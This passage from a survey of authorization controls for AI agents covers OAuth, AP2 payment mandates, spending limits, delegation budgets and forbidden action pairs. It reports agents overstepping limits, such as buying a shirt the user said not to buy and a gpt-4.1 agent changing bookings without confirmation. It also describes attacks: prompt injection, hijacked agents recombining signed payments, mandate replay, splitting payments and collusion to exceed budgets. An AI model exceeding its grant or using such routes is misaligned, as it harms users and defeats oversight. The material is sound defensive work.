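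If the bank offered narrower scopes, such as "transfer up to $500", it would need one for every combination of values it wanted to distinguish. Distinguishing 3 accounts, 20 recipients and 10 ranges of amounts would take 3 × 20 × 10 = 600 scopes, and distinguishing 4 purposes as well would take 2,400. In general, if a call has k fields and the bank divides them into n₁, n₂, …, nₖ values, it needs n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ scopes. A typed rule needs only k conditions, one for each field, because a program tests the actual values when the call arrives. The scopes are also less exact, since $100 and $101 will usually fall into the same range.

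Some values aren't known when the user gives permission. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account. The amount depends on the balance Citi reports. *Mandato*'s constraints can cap the payment but can't require it to be a quarter of the balance. PAuth, Sharma and colleagues' system, handles such cases by deriving the expected call from the wording of the task.

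Sharma and colleagues also object to spending caps in general, because a limit of $500 does not entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. This is a fair criticism of standing limits. An entry for a single task can avoid the problem by requiring the amount to equal $100 and the recipient to be Bob, but then someone has to write a new entry for each task.

Some operands are easy to include. OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents*, the documentation of an existing authorization product, shows how to let a task post messages to only one Slack channel. The permission can also expire, for example after ten minutes or two calls. This works well because channels have fixed names and a company can list them. The example puts no condition on the text of the message.

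Many tools for agents don't have scopes. *Exposed by Design* (2026) examined 414 internet-facing servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol and found that 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth. Most of the servers required no authentication or accepted a fixed token. The sample does not cover servers on companies' internal networks.

### What Rich Authorization Requests add

The IETF has a way to include operands in OAuth. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023; RFC 9396) defines a field in which an application describes in detail the access it wants, either in place of a scope or alongside one. It is a Proposed Standard, so unlike Saha's draft it has been through the IETF's approval process. In the main example, an application asks to pay 123.50 euros to Merchant A and gives the merchant's account number.

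The authorization server, which issues OAuth's access tokens, asks the user to consent to these details. It must refuse a request that has an unknown type, an unknown field or an invalid value, or that lacks a required field. It must also make the approved details available to the service that carries out the payment, so that the service can enforce the operands by comparing the requested payment with the one the user approved.

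Such a request covers every combination of the actions and data it lists. An application that lists "read" and "write" as actions and "contacts" and "photos" as data is requesting all four combinations. If it only needs to read contacts and write photos, it has to send two descriptions, just as a principal needs two entries in *Mandato*.

Each service also defines its own types and fields. Permission to write may include permission to read at one service but not at another, so Lodderstedt and colleagues give no standard method for deciding whether one request covers more than another. An agent that deals with many services has to know each one's types in advance. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for applications to look up descriptions of the types, but it too is an individual draft, not a standard.

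According to Sharma and colleagues, every call still needs its own authorization under this scheme, so the user has to confirm each step. That is true if the request gives an exact amount, as in the example. But RFC 9396 lets the service choose the fields, so a bank could define a type with a maximum amount and let one consent cover several payments. The objection is stronger for values that are known only once the agent is working, such as the quarter of a balance.

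### When a correct policy loses its meaning

Even a rule with the right operands may not limit the agent if part of the rule is lost before it reaches the service. In Zhou and Zhang's example of the summary for Alice, the policy correctly records both the content and the recipient, but the credential that the system makes from it contains only a general permission to send mail. The service's check is also correct, and a more thorough check of the credential would not help, because the credential does not contain the restrictions.

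Zhou and Zhang state a condition that rules this out. Let E be all the effects that the credentials and checks, taken together, let the agent bring about. Let A be the effects that the approved policy allows, and let α be a mapping that restates the effects in E in the policy's terms, for example from "delivery to this address" to "sent to Alice". The implementation preserves the policy if

α(E) ⊆ A.

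The policy must allow everything that the implementation allows. In the mail example, A contains one effect, the delivery of the summary to Alice, while E contains the delivery of any message to any address. A message to Bob is in α(E) but not in A, so the condition fails. The implementation doesn't have to allow everything the policy allows, because blocking some permitted mail makes more work for the user but gives the agent no extra authority. Meeting the condition doesn't establish that A is what the user wanted. For that, Zhou and Zhang recommend showing her the limits clearly when she approves them and recording the version she approved.

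E depends on both the credentials and the checks, so a broad credential is not always a violation. A *Mandato* entry could limit the agent to one message, sent to Alice, with the approved summary as its text. If only the proxy holds the mail credential, that message is the only one the agent can send, however broad the credential is. If the agent has a copy, it can bypass the proxy and write to Bob. Several of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey keep credentials with an intermediary for this reason. The rebooking grant needs the same arrangement if the airline's credential allows any change to any booking.

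A program can check the condition automatically only if the policy and the descriptions of the tools' effects are in a language simple enough for the program to settle every comparison, which is another argument for small constraint languages. Automatic checking also requires that the mapping α, like an effect contract, leave nothing out, though it may include too much, and that every route to an effect pass through the checks. If the policy limits a running total, the program must also compare whole sequences of actions, because checking a single payment doesn't account for what the agent has already spent.

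## Payments under mandates and spending limits

Payments suit typed rules better than any other action an agent can take. Every payment already has an amount, a currency and a payee, because a bank cannot move money without them. It also passes through at least one company that can refuse it. Google, the card networks and several smaller firms have built controls for agents that use these fields. Some use signed mandates that describe a purchase in advance, and others put limits on a card.

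### How AP2 authorizes a purchase

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. Version 0.2 was in force in November 2026. Early publicity described "intent" and "cart" mandates, but FARIGATE, a small implementer of the protocol, notes in its documentation that v0.2 works differently.

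AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and the agent presents it to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how the agent pays, and it goes to the companies that supply and process the payment. UCP (2026), which specifies a shopping protocol that can use AP2, states that the checkout mandate "protects business" and the payment mandate "protects funds".

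A mandate is closed when it authorizes one particular purchase. The merchant signs the final basket, including the items and total, and a program computes a digital fingerprint of it. Both closed mandates contain this fingerprint, so a thief cannot use a stolen payment mandate for a different basket. If the user is present, she sees the basket and signs the closed mandates herself on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that ordinary code controls and no language model can alter.

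If she will be away, she signs open mandates instead. An open mandate contains constraints on a future purchase and identifies the agent's cryptographic key. Once the agent has found something to buy, it signs the closed mandates with that key and presents them with the open ones. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires the party checking the mandates to test every constraint and to treat any it does not recognize as failed.

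In the documentation's running example, a user approves one pair of limited-edition gold trainers, from one shop, for at most $200. Her open mandates expire after an hour. The agent finds the trainers at $199, the shop signs the basket, and the agent closes both mandates. Three parties then run checks:

| Party | What it receives | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Checkout mandate | The basket is the one it signed, and the shop and items are on the user's lists |
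| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet, and sometimes the card network | Payment mandate | The amount, the payee and any other payment constraints, before it releases a means of payment |
| Merchant's payment processor | Means of payment | It is valid for this basket |

All these checks must run in ordinary code. The designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists every language model in the system, including the user's own shopping agent, as a potential attacker. Companies that do not have to trust the agent therefore enforce the checks outside it.

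It is unclear how much real shopping runs on AP2. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent payment security, found no widely adopted reference implementation early in the year. In July 2026 Lumar, which assesses websites' readiness for agents, knew of early pilots but no verified production deployment by a third party. Google's published sample agents use mock payment providers. The evidence for AP2 is therefore mostly its design, and nobody has yet reported how often its checks stop a bad purchase.

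### What an open mandate can express

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines constraints on the amount, payee, card or account, and date of a payment. It also allows repeated payments, subject to a minimum interval, a maximum number and a total budget. A checkout mandate has only two standard constraints, which list the permitted merchants and the permitted items with their quantities.

The list identifies items by product identifier. This works for trainers, because a shop has a fixed code for each model and size. It works less well for another example in AP2's documentation, in which a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage, bought as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The price limit can be expressed as an amount range. No standard constraint covers "close to the main stage", so someone has to turn that phrase into a list of acceptable tickets, perhaps before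 the venue has published any.

The trainers example has a similar gap. The basket the shop signs includes a policy of "30-day returns", but neither checkout constraint tests it. If the shop had offered the same trainers at the same price with no returns, the agent could still have closed the mandates.

AP2 lets developers add a constraint if they name it, define its fields and specify how a program evaluates it. A traveller's mandate could then require a refundable fare. But a merchant that has not implemented the constraint must treat it as failed, which stops the sale unless the user returns to approve it. Stopping the sale is safe, but custom constraints are useful only to the extent that merchants adopt them.

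AP2's money fields could also lead programs to confuse dollars with cents, an error Faramesh's standard form is meant to prevent. The maximum of an amount range is a whole number of cents, so 20000 means $200, but a short example on the same page gives a maximum of 100.50. For budgets, the page specifies only "number" and shows 1000.00, which one program could read as $1,000 and another as 1,000 cents, or $10.

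According to the documentation, the constraints keep the worst-case financial impact "strictly bounded" even if an attacker steers the agent towards a bad product. This is a strong assurance for the trainers, since the worst outcome is paying $200 for the right shoe, but for a holiday with a long list of permitted hotels and airlines, the bound is the whole $3,000 budget.

### Agent cards and merchant categories

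Most shops already take cards, so a card with limits can work without any new protocol on the merchant's side. In June 2026 Visa and OpenAI announced such a plan. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), users would set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, and Visa would handle fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* adds that Visa would issue card credentials that only one agent can use. A stolen credential would therefore not work through another agent.

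OpenAI is responsible for browsing, evaluating the options and carrying out the purchase, according to Quartz (2026). If a user asks for wireless headphones under $150, Visa can enforce the $150 limit, but OpenAI handles the choice of headphones.

Card issuers can also restrict spending by merchant category. Each merchant that accepts cards has a four-digit category code for its main line of business, such as supermarkets or airlines. An issuer can decline a charge from any category the cardholder has not allowed, which stops an agent with a grocery budget from paying a jeweller. But the code does not show what was bought. A supermarket sells groceries, wine and gift cards under one code, and a gift card is nearly as useful to a thief as cash. An airline has the same code for refundable fares, non-refundable fares and upgrades.

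A program needs the basket itself to tell these purchases apart. *Agentic checkout*, the documentation of one developer's wallet for agents, describes a way to get it. The agent assembles a basket with a merchant that supports a suitable protocol and asks the wallet to pay. The wallet then fetches the basket directly from the merchant, discards the agent's version, and checks the merchant, the total, and the category and price of each item. A rule against gift cards would work if the merchant labels them correctly. However, the method is limited to merchants that share their baskets, while a category code is available for any card payment.

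Dakota, a payments company, lets a customer cap both the total amount and the number of an agent's payments within a period, either for each payee or across all payees. If only the individual payees have caps, adding a payee raises the total the agent can spend. An agent allowed to pay each of three suppliers $500 a month can spend $1,500 in all, and adding a fourth supplier on the same terms raises this to $2,000. Dakota therefore lets a customer add a payee only if the rule also has an overall cap.

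### ActWithin and the wrong payment in a valid batch

A payment can satisfy all these limits and still be the wrong one, even if the payer has approved its exact amount and recipient. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this happens when an agent pays a batch of bills while the payer is away.

In one example, an agent has to make four payments, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. For each payment, the payer has approved the original recipient and one replacement, in case a correction is needed. She has also approved a rule allowing at most one payment to go to its replacement. Later the business decides that the 12-unit payment should go to its replacement and the others to their original recipients. The payments fall due before the payment service can verify this decision, and an attacker has taken over the agent.

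The attacker cannot invent a payment, because the service accepts only the eight that the payer signed. But he can make the wrong combination of them, sending the 12 units to the original recipient, who should no longer get them, and some of the 4-unit payments to replacements who should not get them either. Each of these transfers has a valid signature and an approved amount and recipient.

Delays between a correction and its enforcement occur with ordinary payments. Zheng and colleagues cite a New York State audit of the City University of New York, where someone cashed an original cheque before the university had stopped it. The university paid $544 twice and never recovered the money. The paper's own example, a batch with pre-approved replacements, is hypothetical.

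#### Counting corrections

ActWithin limits the number of replacements, here to one, rather than their total amount. A cap on the total would have to be at least 12 to allow the correction the business wants, but a cap of 12 would also allow all three 4-unit replacements.

| Limit on replacements | Wrong payments in the worst case | Total |
|---|---|---|
| At most 12 units | The original payment of 12 and three replacements of 4 | 24 |
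| At most one payment | The original payment of 12 and one replacement of 4 | 16 |

Zheng and colleagues prove that no other check can reduce the 16 units without blocking a plan that the payer approved. If the attacker submits the complete plan in which only the second payment goes to its replacement, the service must let all four payments through, because the payer approved that plan and the service has no evidence that the business has chosen another. Two of the payments are wrong, one of 12 units and one of 4, which total 16.

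The same reasoning works for larger batches. Let q be the number of corrections that the payer allows, and suppose that a correction changes the recipient but not the amount. Under the count limit, the largest possible sum of wrong payments is

the sum of the 2q largest payments in the batch,

or the whole batch if it has fewer than 2q payments. Under the tightest workable amount cap, it is

H + K,

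where H is the sum of the q largest payments and K is the largest sum that the attacker can make from the remaining payments without exceeding H. In the example H is 12 and K is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, which gives 24. If the four payments were 6 units each, H and K would both be 6, and the two limits would allow the same loss of 12. Counting helps when the batch contains small payments that fit together under a cap set for a large one.

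#### What the guarantee assumes

The result holds only if the payer has approved every combination of up to q corrections and nothing the service can observe before the deadline, such as a signed notice or a different account balance, distinguishes one approved plan from another. All payments must also go through one trusted system that counts only successful payments and updates its records in the same step as the transfer. The formula for the amount cap also holds only if the attacker's mix of payments can settle in time.

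The service should verify the current plan before a payment is due whenever it can, which reduces the risk for that payment to zero. If only some payments can wait for verification, the formulas apply to the rest. The count does not protect the payer from disruption, because an attacker can use up the one permitted replacement and the service will then refuse the correct replacement. The guarantee also does not cover how likely an attack is or how much of the money the payer might recover.

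#### Results

Zheng and colleagues calculated the worst cases for two sets of payment amounts, constructing the recipients and corrections themselves. One set contains 356,613 simulated transactions from IBM's AMLSim, which generates data for money-laundering research. The other contains 1,980 amounts from test scenarios. The table shows how much the total worst-case loss falls when a count replaces the amount cap.

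| Batch | AMLSim amounts | Scenario amounts |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 64 payments, a quarter may be corrected | 16.23–16.88% | 10.12–12.52% |
| 64 payments, one may be corrected | 1.32% | 0.58% |
| Any size tested, at least half may be corrected | 0% | 0% |

When they kept the scenarios' original payment sequences and allowed one correction, the reduction was only 2.69%. They also ran both limits in existing software from the cryptocurrency wallet maker MetaMask, with eight payments and two permitted corrections. Both limits allowed all 37 approved plans to finish, and the worst wrong total fell 13.74%, from 93,962 to 81,056 units of test currency.

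These gains are modest, and the paper presents the study as exploratory. The team widened the range of batches after earlier results had shown little benefit, and had no separate data to confirm the larger figures. Software that counts payments is not new, and an administrator who set the right count by hand would get the same protection. The study is more useful for showing how much risk remains under the best possible limit, which is two thirds of the batch in the four-payment example. Tighter rules on amounts or recipients cannot remove that risk, because they do not establish which plan the payer has chosen.

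AP2 has some of the parts for such a limit, including a maximum number of payments under one mandate. It also limits an agent's ability to close overlapping mandates, which may prevent the problem. Zheng and colleagues have not built or tested a version for AP2.

### Choices left open inside a budget

In ActWithin, the payer has made a decision, but the payment service cannot access it in time. A traveller who asks an agent to book a holiday for up to $3,000 may not even have decided whether to pay more for a refundable booking. The agent might find the same flights and hotel for $2,700 with no refund or $2,950 with a full refund. Both options are within the budget and have the same payees, currency and dates.

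Which one is better depends on how likely she is to cancel. If she cares only about the average cost, the refundable version is cheaper when

2,950 × (1 − p) < 2,700,

where p is the probability that she cancels. This is true when p is above about 8.5%. A traveller with a sick parent may well be above that figure, and one with firm plans may be below it. Her approval of $3,000 contains no information about p. Lowering the limit would not help, since a budget of $2,800 would rule out the refundable version and leave only the one that could cost her everything she paid.

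Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of the company Integria AI, argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) that "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." In Wagman's example, a family gives an agent a holiday budget of $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that leaves out checked bags. The family authorized every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

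Typed rules could have prevented more of this than her conclusion suggests. An airline could put the travel dates, baggage allowance and refund terms in a signed basket, and a program can compute the distance from a hotel to the beach. Wagman's example of a better instruction, "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", is a typed rule that refers nonrefundable purchases to a person. But AP2's standard constraints do not cover these facts. Its only date constraint applies to the day of payment, so flights on the wrong weekend would satisfy it.

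The family would also have to think of each rule beforehand, which is harder. People often discover what they want from a holiday by comparing offers, and may accept a longer drive to the beach for a much nicer hotel. Wagman wants mandates to record priorities and acceptable trade-offs as well as limits. A program can check a trade-off that the user has written as a formula, such as $20 less per night for every ten minutes of driving, but few families could write a formula that covers every offer they might see.

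This freedom also allows a conflict of interest. OpenAI takes no share of purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, the payment feature it launched in November 2026, but Wagman points out that business models change. If a hotel paid the agent's provider for bookings, the agent could choose that hotel at $2,950 over a better one at $2,700, and either booking would pass the mandate's checks. She proposes a duty of loyalty like those financial regulation imposes on brokers and advisers, with disclosure of paid influence.

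### Whether signed records settle disputes

Mandates might still be enough for disputes if they established who was at fault. AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* argues that a card network can compare the signed checkout mandate with the customer's complaint. The merchant and the payment processor also sign receipts, which refer to the mandates by their fingerprints. An adjudicator can recompute the fingerprints, check the signatures and constraints, and see what the user approved and what the merchant agreed to sell. No party can later alter its part of the record undetected.

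The record should be good evidence for many complaints. It shows whether the shop charged $249 for the $199 trainers, or whether the agent bought a model that was not on the list. If the user herself approved a basket that listed the fare as non-refundable, she will find it hard to argue that she wasn't told.

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a dispute that today's records do not settle. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The retailer may have accepted a general permission that the user granted weeks earlier.

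Requiring a mandate could prevent this purchase. The user would not sign a payment mandate for a task that only involves searching, so a credential provider that follows AP2 would refuse to release a means of payment. This works only if the agent has no other way to pay, such as a card stored in the user's account at the shop, and no older mandate authorizes the purchase. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which makes it less likely that an older mandate is still valid.

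The holiday is different, because a complete and accurate record would show an adjudicator that the agent had kept to every constraint, including the family's $5,000 limit. That would not establish whether the flights were a reasonable reading of the family's request, because the mandates contain only what the family and the agent turned into constraints. According to its documentation, AP2 provides supporting evidence for payment networks and leaves dispute resolution outside the protocol.

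Visa has acknowledged a similar difficulty. Fortune (2026) quotes Visa's Forestell on cases where the customer's intent and the merchant's processing were both in order but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". To prevent this, he said, Visa was changing how it issues card credentials and collects data. Better data would help establish what happened, but someone would still have to bear the loss.

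#### Who bears the loss

According to Wagman, no current rule determines who bears the loss when an agent had authority to pay but judged badly. Existing card protections may give the customer a remedy, but they do not clearly assign that loss. The candidates she lists are the user who gave a vague instruction, the provider whose model misread it, the merchant whose agent obtained worse terms, the platform that ranked the options and the company that processed the payment.

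She suggests assigning the loss in advance, for example to whichever party could have prevented it most cheaply. When card companies introduced chip cards, they similarly made the party that had not adopted the chip liable for certain counterfeit fraud. For the holiday, this test identifies more than one party. The provider was best placed to ask about refunds before booking, and the airline was best placed to state clearly that its counteroffer excluded bags. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing the protocols will agree on an answer, because each would prefer someone else to bear the loss.

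US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. As Luitel describes it, the bill would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, and would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority. It would not expressly require a chain of evidence connecting the agent's provider, the retailer and the payment service.

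OpenAI currently avoids much of the problem by requiring a person to approve every purchase through ChatGPT Wallet. With that step, the family in Wagman's example could have noticed the wrong weekend before paying. She expects this safeguard to disappear and thinks it should, because an agent that needs approval for each purchase is only "a faster checkout button".

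## Limits that span several actions, agents and retries

A program that checks each call by itself will allow any number of purchases that each satisfy the rules, even if the agent has already bought the same thing. A person who approves every purchase may notice the duplicate.

Armesto and Kolb put the problem as a proposition: authorizing each action in a sequence is necessary, but not sufficient, to authorize the sequence. In their notation, a sequence α = (a₁, …, aₖ) is authorized if

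a₁ ∈ D₁, …, aₖ ∈ Dₖ, and G(α) is true.

Dⱼ is the set of actions that the agent may take at step j, and G is a condition on the whole sequence, for example on the order of the steps or their cumulative risk.

Separation of duties, an old safeguard against fraud, is a limit that spans several actions. A company may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but forbid her to do both in the same workflow. To enforce this rule, a program needs a record of who drafted the payment, and the call to approve the payment may not include that record.

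Armesto and Kolb add that a supervisor can approve a whole workflow containing steps that nobody could take outside it. This is consistent with the proposition only if that approval counts as authorization for each step.

### Splitting, repetition and timing

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment control system designed by its authors' company, ChainIT, and reports no tests of it. In its example, a finance director lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud-services vendors up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month.

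With only the $5,000 cap, the agent could pay a $12,000 invoice in three parts of $4,000, or pay $4,000 every day. The cap limits the size of each payment but not the number of payments, so it doesn't limit the total. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments*, warn that valid payments can exceed the intended spending through repetition, splitting or timing. Colluding agents can also divide the payments among themselves so that each agent stays within its own rules.

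The monthly limit stops the daily payments after the sixth payment, when they total $24,000. But if the limit resets on the first of the month, the agent can spend $25,000 on 30 September and another $25,000 on 1 October. A limit on total spending over any 30 consecutive days would prevent this.

Neither version stops the agent from splitting the $12,000 invoice, because the three parts fit within $25,000. If the director wants a person to look at every large purchase, the program has to add up the payments for each invoice. The call must therefore include an invoice number that the program can verify.

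### Two payments at once

A cumulative limit can also fail because of how a program checks it. Blackburn and colleagues consider two $4,000 payments that arrive together when only $5,000 of the monthly limit remains.

| Step | Without a reservation | With a reservation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The check on A finds $5,000 left and allows A | The program finds $5,000 left and holds $4,000 for A |
| 2 | The check on B also finds $5,000 left and allows B | The program finds $1,000 left and refuses B |
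| 3 | Both payments run, for a total of $8,000 | A runs, for a total of $4,000 |
| Result | $3,000 over the limit | $1,000 still available |

Without a reservation, each check is correct when it runs, but neither accounts for the other payment. The program has to read the balance and hold the money in one indivisible step. If these were separate steps, B's check could read the old balance between them.

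*Global Coherence* (2026) shows that, in general, agents that each check only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget. It offers two remedies. One is a common ledger that checks the total before each action takes effect, as in the right-hand column. The other is to divide the budget in advance, which is less flexible. If two agents each received $2,500 of the remaining $5,000, neither could make a $4,000 payment, although the company can afford one. *Agent Contracts* (2026) would reduce this problem by keeping 10–15% of the budget in reserve and returning finished agents' unused shares to a common pool.

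Reservations can also block work that would fit the budget when its cost is uncertain, because they have to cover the highest likely cost. An invoice for a fixed amount doesn't have this problem. In one experiment in *Token Budgets* (2026), three agents share a budget of 60 units and each tries to reserve 31 before calling a language model, so only one reservation fits at a time. The budget would have covered all three calls if each had used 15 units.

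### Timeouts and revocation

Zhou and Zhang describe a user who wants exactly one item. Her agent delegates the purchase to two other agents and permits each to buy one. She may end up with two items even though both agents obey their limits. A shared reservation prevents this, because once one agent has reserved the only permitted item, none is left for the other.

Now suppose A sends the order and gets no reply before its time limit. The shop may have sold the item and failed to confirm it, or it may never have received the order. If the program releases the reservation, B could buy a second item. Zhou and Zhang recommend treating the item as possibly bought until the shop or some other record confirms what happened. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, applies a similar rule to computing resources. It releases a reservation if it has confirmation that the operation never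 started, and charges the maximum if the outcome is unclear and it has no better measurement.

The program can query the shop to find out what happened to the original order, which Blackburn and colleagues require before any new payment attempt. It can also repeat the order under the same identifier, so that a shop with duplicate detection does not sell the item twice. But the shop may block the duplicate without disclosing whether the original order succeeded, in which case B still can't safely buy anything.

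If the user revokes the grant while the order is unresolved, the program can block a retry, but it can't cancel the order without the shop's cooperation. It should therefore keep a record of the order and the version of the grant that authorized it, in case the item still arrives.

In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue that dividing a budget between agents is not enough when replies get lost or operations finish after a timeout. They represent the budget as credits, each of which only one agent can hold. Before acting, the agent converts credits into a reservation that states the effect, the recipient, the maximum charge and an identifier. A gateway accepts the operation only after checking its signed permit. Zhu and Wang report that spending stayed within the budget in all the sequences of crashes, retries, duplicates and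 late completions they evaluated.

### Why duplicate detection misses a replanned retry

Duplicate detection works if the software repeats a failed request with the same identifier. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead make a new plan after a timeout. It may change the details, split the request or use another tool, and the new request then has a new identifier.

Suppose a $4,000 payment times out and the agent replaces it with two payments of $2,000. The payment service treats all three as separate requests. The cumulative limit catches the mistake only when little of the limit is left. If $5,000 remained before the first payment, the $4,000 reserved for that payment leaves $1,000, and the program refuses both new payments. If $20,000 remained, the program allows them, and the vendor may receive $8,000.

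A better safeguard ties the reservation to the invoice, so that the $4,000 counts as paid whichever tool the agent uses next and however many payments it makes. But open-ended tasks often have nothing like an invoice number. If an agent gets no reply from one caterer and books another, a program may be unable to tell whether the new booking replaces the old one or adds to it.

### Using one authorization twice

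An attacker or a faulty retry can also submit the same authorization more than once. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in AP2, the payment protocol described in the previous section. They found that the AP2 specification they examined did not require the party checking a mandate to accept it only once, so a valid mandate could authorize a second payment before it expired. For example, an attacker might obtain a mandate from a company's debugging logs and send it again.

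The proposed remedy is a program that records a unique number from each mandate and rejects any later request with that number. It also compares a digital fingerprint of the task, agent, merchant and permitted scope with one in the mandate, so nobody can use the mandate for a different merchant or task.

In simulations, this program stopped every attack and a baseline version stopped none, but the baseline lacked both checks, so it was almost certain to fail. The speed result is more informative, with the checks taking about 3.8 milliseconds on average at 10,000 transactions per second.

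The program marks the number as used before it forwards the payment. If the payment then fails, a legitimate retry with the same mandate fails too. Blackburn and colleagues would instead answer a retry with the result of the original attempt, which avoids a second payment and tells the agent the outcome. Neither method stops a replanned retry if the agent can get a new authorization for it.

### Budgets along a delegation chain

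When agents delegate to other agents, limits have to pass down with the work. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a program outside the model that gives each session six ceilings:

- how many times agents may delegate further;
- the total potential damage, which Muruaga calls the blast radius;
- the number of irreversible effects;
- the sensitivity of the data;
- how far agents may combine actions from different domains;
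- the cost of computing.

A ceiling can fall but not rise when one agent delegates to another. The second agent also inherits the amount already used.

For potential damage, the company gives each resource a score between 0 and 1 based on how many people or systems it affects, how hard the damage is to reverse and how sensitive the data is. An agent can reach a resource if

score ≤ ceiling − amount already used.

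By default, the damage ceiling falls to 0.7 of its previous value at each delegation. The table shows the effect using three of Muruaga's illustrative scores, assuming the main agent starts with a ceiling of 1 and uses 0.2 before delegating.

| Agent | Ceiling | Remaining | Calendar entry (0.14) | Shared document (0.40) | Customer record (0.72) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 1.00 | 0.80 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
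| Its sub-agent | 0.70 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The sub-agent's own sub-agent | 0.49 | 0.29 | Yes | No | No |

Muruaga proves that no agent can reach more than the agent that delegated to it. The proof assumes that the scores are consistent and that the program tracks what agents have already used. It compares agents along a single chain, so it does not limit the combined use of two sub-agents with the same parent. If each has 0.50 remaining, they could use 1.00 in total, more than the main agent's 0.80, unless the program counts both agents' use in a common record.

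*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that avoids this by subtracting each sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. Its budgets cover tokens (the units of text a model processes), tool calls and dollars. A parent with ten tool calls that gives four to each of two sub-agents keeps two, so the three agents together can still make only ten. A parent with permission to buy one item could pass that permission to only one sub-agent, which would prevent the problem in Zhou and Zhang's example.

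The subtraction has to be correct. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent with ten calls could give a sub-agent −5 calls and end up with 15. Version 0.0.4 fixed this. The dollar limit also relies on the developer's application to report what the agents have spent, because the library has no price data.

Sikaroudi's main experiment tests a rule about the order of actions, another condition that G can contain. An airline's agent had to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking, while simulated customers pressed it to skip this step. A standard agent running on gpt-4.1 made unconfirmed changes in 13 of 50 tasks. The Concordat agent made none, because the library withheld the booking-change tools from the model until the customer had said yes. This result was guaranteed, since the library and the scoring used the same test for a "yes". The more useful finding is that the restriction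 did not significantly reduce the number of completed tasks. The experiment did not test how budgets pass between agents.

### Forbidden combinations

A budget can't express a rule such as "read confidential files or send external mail, but not both". Muruaga therefore adds a list of pairs of action types that must not occur in the same session. The program keeps a history of the session and blocks any action that would complete a pair. A separate list can hold longer sequences, such as reading a file, copying it and then sending the copy to a colleague.

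Muruaga's composition theorem covers outcomes that require at least two types of action, such as data theft by reading and sending. If the list includes, for every forbidden outcome, a pair of action types that the outcome requires, no sequence the program allows can produce a forbidden outcome. This is because the program refuses the later action of a listed pair, in either order, when it finds the earlier one in the history.

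The theorem assumes that the list is complete, that it does not change during the session, and that the program decides on one action at a time. If the program decided on two actions at once, a read and a send could both pass while the history was still empty, just as payments A and B could both pass against the old balance.

Some tasks require two actions that the program forbids in combination. "Read the sales records and email a summary to our partner" requires both reading and sending. If the declared task explicitly authorizes both, the program can lift the ban on that pair for the session. It then needs a typed rule on the recipient to prevent a message to someone else, but Muruaga leaves it to other tools to check the details of individual calls.

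Separation of duties is also awkward to express this way. The company's rule depends on who took each step, but the history covers the whole session, whichever agent acted. Pairing "draft payment" with "approve payment" would therefore block even a second agent from approving.

#### Tests of the combination rules

Muruaga tested the program on InjecAgent, a public set of attacks on agents. It blocked all 544 attempts at data theft, but 39.9% of those attempts succeeded when Muruaga removed one pair from the list, so the protection depends heavily on the list being complete. Even with the full list, 60.4% of another 510 attacks aimed at direct harm succeeded, because a single permitted action was enough.

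In AgentDojo, a simulated environment with office, banking, travel and chat tasks, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one. Without the program, attacks that sent data or money out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the environment, and none succeeded with it. Muruaga also ran Progent, an existing system that checks individual tool calls, with hand-written rules. Progent also stopped every attack and let agents complete a similar share of tasks, so these results are not evidence that combination rules stop more attacks than good rules on single calls.

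The program also blocked useful work. Across 949 pairings of a task and an attack, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. An attacker can read a file in one session and send it in the next, because each session starts with an empty history. Muruaga acknowledges this gap and has not yet built tracking across sessions.

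### Dependence on one supplier

All these limits rely on what a program can add up or find on a list. Suppose an agent buys machine parts every week from the cheapest approved supplier. Each order is within the price limit, and the total is within budget. After two years one supplier has received every order and the others have stopped making the parts, so the company now depends on a single supplier, although nobody decided that it should.

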